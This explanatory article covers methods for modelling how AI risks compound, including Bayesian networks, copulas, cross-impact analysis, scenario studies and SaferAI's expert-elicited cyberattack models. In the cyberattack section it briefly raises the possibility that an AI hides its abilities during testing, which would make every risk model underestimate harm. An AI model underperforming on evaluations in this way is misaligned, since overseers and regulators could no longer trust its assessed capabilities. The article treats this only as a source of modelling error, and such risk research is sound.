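A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. It needs a table for each risk that gives the risk's probability for every combination of its direct causes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends such networks for harms that depend on several factors at once. Its example connects misalignment, insufficient testing and adversarial attacks to harmful outcomes.

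Here is a smaller network with invented numbers. A developer tests a model too little with a probability of 30%, and someone mounts a serious attack on the model with a probability of 20%. Both have an arrow to "major harm", which has this table:

| Insufficient testing | Attack | Chance of major harm |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1% |
| Yes | No | 5% |
| No | Yes | 10% |
| Yes | Yes | 60% |

There is no arrow between testing and attacks, so they are independent, and both occur 6% of the time. The overall chance of harm is

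$$0.56 \times 0.01 + 0.24 \times 0.05 + 0.14 \times 0.10 + 0.06 \times 0.60 \approx 0.068$$

More than half of this total comes from the 6% of cases with both problems. If the arrows are right, thorough testing would cut the chance of harm from 6.8% to 2.8%. The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. If major harm has occurred, the chance that testing was insufficient is 71%.

A table of pairs would record that insufficient testing raises the chance of harm from 2.8% to 16%, and that an attack raises it from 2.2% to 25%. Those figures are correct, but they are consistent with any value between 51% and 80% in the last row of the network's table, so an expert has to fill in that row directly.

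In a Bayesian network of yes-or-no risks, a risk with $k$ direct causes needs $2^k$ probabilities. The network stays small if each risk has few causes, but a single risk with nine causes would need 512 probabilities. Leaving out arrows reduces this number, but each missing arrow is an assumption that two risks are unrelated once their causes are known. An arrow left out by oversight has the same effect as a deliberate assumption, whereas a blank cell in a matrix can mean that nobody assessed that pair of risks.

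Leaving a shared cause out of the diagram can distort the estimate. Suppose an intense race between developers leads to both careless testing and attacks, so that the two coincide 15% of the time instead of 6%, although each is as common as before. The chance of harm is then 10.9%. Adding the race to the diagram would fix the error, but someone has to think of it. Touzet and colleagues call the diagram a strong assumption that can be difficult to validate.

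The arrows can't form a loop either. If a race produces dangerous systems and those systems intensify the race, the analyst must split both into time steps (the race this year, the systems next year, and so on) and supply probabilities for each step.

### Copulas

A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into one. The analyst first describes each risk on its own, for instance by the losses it could cause, and then chooses a copula to set how the losses move together:

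$$P(X \le x \text{ and } Y \le y) = C\big(F_X(x),\, F_Y(y)\big)$$

Here $F_X(x)$ is the chance that the first loss is at most $x$, $F_Y(y)$ is the chance that the second loss is at most $y$, and $C$ is the copula. The losses are independent if the copula multiplies the two chances, $C(u,v) = uv$.

This approach requires no theory about causes, which is convenient when nobody has one. But the choice of copula matters most in the worst cases. Suppose two kinds of AI failure each have a 1% chance per year of causing a severe loss:

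| Copula | Chance of two severe losses in one year |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10,000 |
| Normal, correlation 0.5 | about 1 in 775 |
| Student's t (four degrees of freedom), correlation 0.5 | about 1 in 350 |

A correlation of 0.5 is consistent with both of the last two rows, so an expert who gives that estimate hasn't settled which one applies. A bank can use past market crashes to choose between them, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. With more than two risks, a normal copula takes one correlation for each pair and derives the rest of the dependence from those, so it assumes how any three risks occur together.

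Touzet and colleagues suggest using copulas to model correlated failures across several AI agents. They also cite a proposal by co-author Elija Perrier to track risk through a multi-stage process by combining copulas with Markov chains, in which each step depends on the one before. They don't fit a copula to AI data.

### Putting numbers on AI-assisted attacks

The most developed attempt to quantify AI risks with Bayesian networks also comes from SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps, and a companion study applies them to cyberattacks:

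1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. The lists they suggest give 560 combinations, which the companion study narrows to nine scenarios.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success splits further into stages such as getting into a network and spreading through it.
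3. Estimate each quantity for a world without AI assistance, using crime statistics and past cases.
4. Pick a benchmark to stand for the AI's ability. The study uses Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. Ask experts what each quantity would be if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, many times over, to get a distribution of yearly damage.

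The four main quantities multiply to give the expected damage. If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success causes $200,000 in damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each quantity by 20%, the expected damage slightly more than doubles ($1.2^4 \approx 2.07$).

The networks include some interactions. The chance of completing a stage is conditional on completing the previous one, and the AI's benchmark score is a common cause that affects many estimates. An analyst can add another common cause, such as the attackers' skill, as an extra node. Murray and colleagues considered using copulas to model dependence without a known cause but left them out for simplicity.

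They also left out the possibility, which they consider plausible, that more people might attempt an attack if attempts succeed more often. If AI doubled the success rate and this doubled the number of attackers, the damage would quadruple instead of double.

The experts answer through a variant of the Delphi method. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and answer again. The simulation draws all its values from one expert at a time. If one expert expects 100 attackers with a 2% success rate and another expects 300 with a 6% rate, keeping each expert's answers together gives an average of ten successes per round of attempts, while averaging each quantity first gives eight.

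Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice mistakes. They sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. They tested only one expert, but anyone who asks experts to review a finished matrix could include a few false grades as a similar check.

### What the cyberattack models found

Murray, Quarks and colleagues built the nine models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. For a single scenario, ransomware against small companies, each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds.

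Repeating that process for the other eight scenarios was too much work, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values. On the one scenario both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large.

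In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It rose most for phishing by amateurs. An AI that could solve every benchmark task would raise the damage well above the October 2025 level.

Two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, showed a decrease. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. According to the simulated experts, AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their estimates also had narrower ranges than those for a world without AI, which removed some of the rare, very expensive outcomes from the average. If the second explanation is right, the decrease is partly an artefact of how the model produced its estimates.

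The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider comparisons between scenarios more useful. Their networks are designed to give the overall chance that an attack succeeds, but not the chance of succeeding at one stage given success at any other.

The nine results also don't add up to a total for cyber risk, because each scenario is narrow and together they leave much out. One scenario follows criminals who steal passwords and sell them to ransomware gangs. Murray and colleagues estimated the gangs' part only roughly, and suggest that future work could connect the two models. Connecting them would show how one risk propagates to another, which a matrix is meant to identify.

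Murray and colleagues point out in the methodology paper that the models also share a cause of error. If testers underestimate what an AI can do, because they didn't try hard enough or because the AI hid its abilities, every model based on those tests will underestimate the risk.

They believe the method also suits biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but they do not claim that it suits diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption. Several of the MIT subdomains, including inequality and the loss of consensus reality, look more like diffuse risks.

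### Reporting the range that remains

Cross-impact analysis can also serve to find out how much the experts' answers leave open. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross‐impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, ask how many times more likely one outcome becomes if another occurs:

$$C_{AB} = \frac{P(A \mid B)}{P(A)} = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that risks A and B are independent, and a ratio of 3 means that A is three times as likely when B occurs. The ratio is the same in both directions, so experts need to judge each pair only once, but it can't show which risk causes the other. Experts may give a range instead of a single value.

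Each answer from the experts rules out some possible joint distributions. A computer then searches the remaining ones for the lowest and highest overall risk. For ten yes-or-no risks, the computer, not the experts, has to keep track of all 1,024 combinations.

Take three AI risks with a 10% chance each, and suppose that a catastrophe follows only if all three occur:

| What the experts have stated | Chance that all three occur |
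|---|---|
| Each risk has a 10% chance | 0–10% |
| Each is also two to four times as likely if one of the others occurs | 0–4% |
| If any two occur, the third is at least 50% likely | 1–4% |

An analyst who wanted a single number after the second statement might take the middle ratio, 3, and multiply 10% by 30% and again by 30% to get 0.9%. This assumes that the first risk affects the third only through the second, which no expert has claimed, and the third statement contradicts the result. The range is better supported because every value in it fits everything the experts said. It also shows that the next question should be about three risks together.

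Salo and colleagues compare the range with the tolerable level of risk. If the highest possible risk is below that level, the system is safe enough. If the lowest is above it, the system is unsafe. Otherwise, the analyst needs more information. With a range of 1% to 4%, a regulator who tolerates 5% can accept the system, one who tolerates 0.5% can refuse permission, and one who tolerates 2% needs more information.

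The same calculation can show experts which answers to a new question would fit their earlier ones, but it can't detect answers that are wrong but consistent with each other. If the true ratio for a pair is 6 and the experts set its upper limit at 4, the true risk may lie outside the reported range.

Salo and colleagues tried the method on a planned nuclear waste repository in Belgium, with nine uncertain factors that form 1,152 scenarios. The risk was the chance that people would receive more than a set dose of radiation. They report only its upper limit:

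| Information used | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of single outcomes | 0.576 |
| Also, limits on the known links between factors | 0.571 |
| Also, near-independence of six factors | 0.427 |

(The figures illustrate the method and aren't evidence about the repository's safety.)

Adding the known links hardly changed the result, even though they included a strong one: a major earthquake makes rapid decay of the barriers 1.6 to 7 times as likely. The large reduction came from stating that six of the nine factors, which form 15 pairs, are almost unrelated. For a matrix of AI risks, this suggests that deliberately marking "no link" can be more informative than marking another link "strong", and that leaving cells blank wastes information.

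The method would be hard to apply to all 24 MIT subdomains, because the computer would have to search over nearly 17 million combinations. The method also needs an estimate of the harm in each combination. For the repository, a computer model helped supply these estimates, but nobody has a comparable model for society's response to AI.

### Scenario studies

Scenario studies avoid this burden by describing a few futures in detail. Salo and colleagues note that many studies develop between four and eight scenarios, although ten factors with five outcomes each allow almost ten million. They warn that total risk will look too low if the analyst ignores the rest. Selecting scenarios with a matrix can make this underestimate worse. One popular method scores influences from −3 to 3, and in a published example only three of 324 scenarios passed its consistency test.

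In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, Undheim and Ahmad combine five stories about the world up to 2075, including one about runaway AI, with projections for 19 indicators of growth or decline. In their model, the world recovers from a single catastrophe within 25 years, but if three to five coincide and have "a modest interaction effect", economic decline alone puts humanity on a path to extinction.

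The difference between these outcomes depends on an interaction effect that Undheim and Ahmad assume. Their abstract doesn't mention cross-impact analysis or any other way of estimating the effect from judgements about pairs. They acknowledge that their many assumptions make the projections uncertain, so the study is better evidence that interactions could matter than that they are this strong.

### How mature is AI risk modelling?

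For AI, these methods have produced few results so far:

| Method | What it adds to a matrix | Main inputs | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Joint effects of several causes | A diagram of causes and a probability table for each risk | Nine models of cyberattacks |
| Copula | Joint losses without a theory of causes | A distribution for each risk and a form of dependence | A proposal for multi-stage processes |
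| Probabilistic cross-impact analysis | The range of risk that the answers allow | Limits on probabilities and ratios, and the harm in each scenario | None by Salo and colleagues, who tested it on nuclear waste |
| Scenario study | An account of how crises could overlap | Assumed shocks and interactions | Projections to 2075 that include runaway AI |

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review from April 2026, calls risk modelling for the most advanced AI "nascent" compared with other safety-critical fields. Its authors include researchers from SaferAI and CARMA who develop risk modelling methods themselves.

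According to the review, some open problems exist because organisations don't apply methods that experts agree on. Others, including how to capture interdependencies, lack scientific or technical consensus. A company that wants to model how its risks compound therefore has no accepted procedure to adopt.

It lists two further difficulties that affect every method in the table. Analysts don't know how best to combine different kinds of evidence, such as incident reports, usage data and tests of an AI's abilities. They also lack guidance on presenting a set of interacting scenarios without reducing it to a single score, which can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is.

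### Using a matrix to choose what to model

Filling in a matrix takes one quick judgement per link, while a network needs several carefully estimated probabilities per risk, so it makes sense to use the matrix first to choose which risks to include in the network. The analyst picks an outcome to explain and traces the strongest links back from it. In the four-risk example from the section on building a matrix, the strongest link into weapons and cyberattacks comes from dangerous capabilities, and the strongest link into dangerous capabilities comes from competitive dynamics. A network for this three-risk chain needs only five probabilities.

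The analyst can then vary each probability within the experts' range to see how much it changes the total chance of harm. In the network for testing and attacks, suppose the experts put the chance of harm when both problems occur between 40% and 80%. The total then varies from 5.6% to 8.0%. If they put the chance of harm when neither occurs between 0.5% and 2%, the total varies only from 6.5% to 7.3%. Further discussion should therefore focus on the chance of harm when both problems occur.

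Many weak links can matter together, as they did in the retina. Before dropping a link, the analyst should therefore ask the experts whether they mean "no link" or "weaker than the others". The analyst can also put some of the weaker links back, first one at a time and then all together. If the total changes by more than the experts' uncertainty about it, those links belong in the model.
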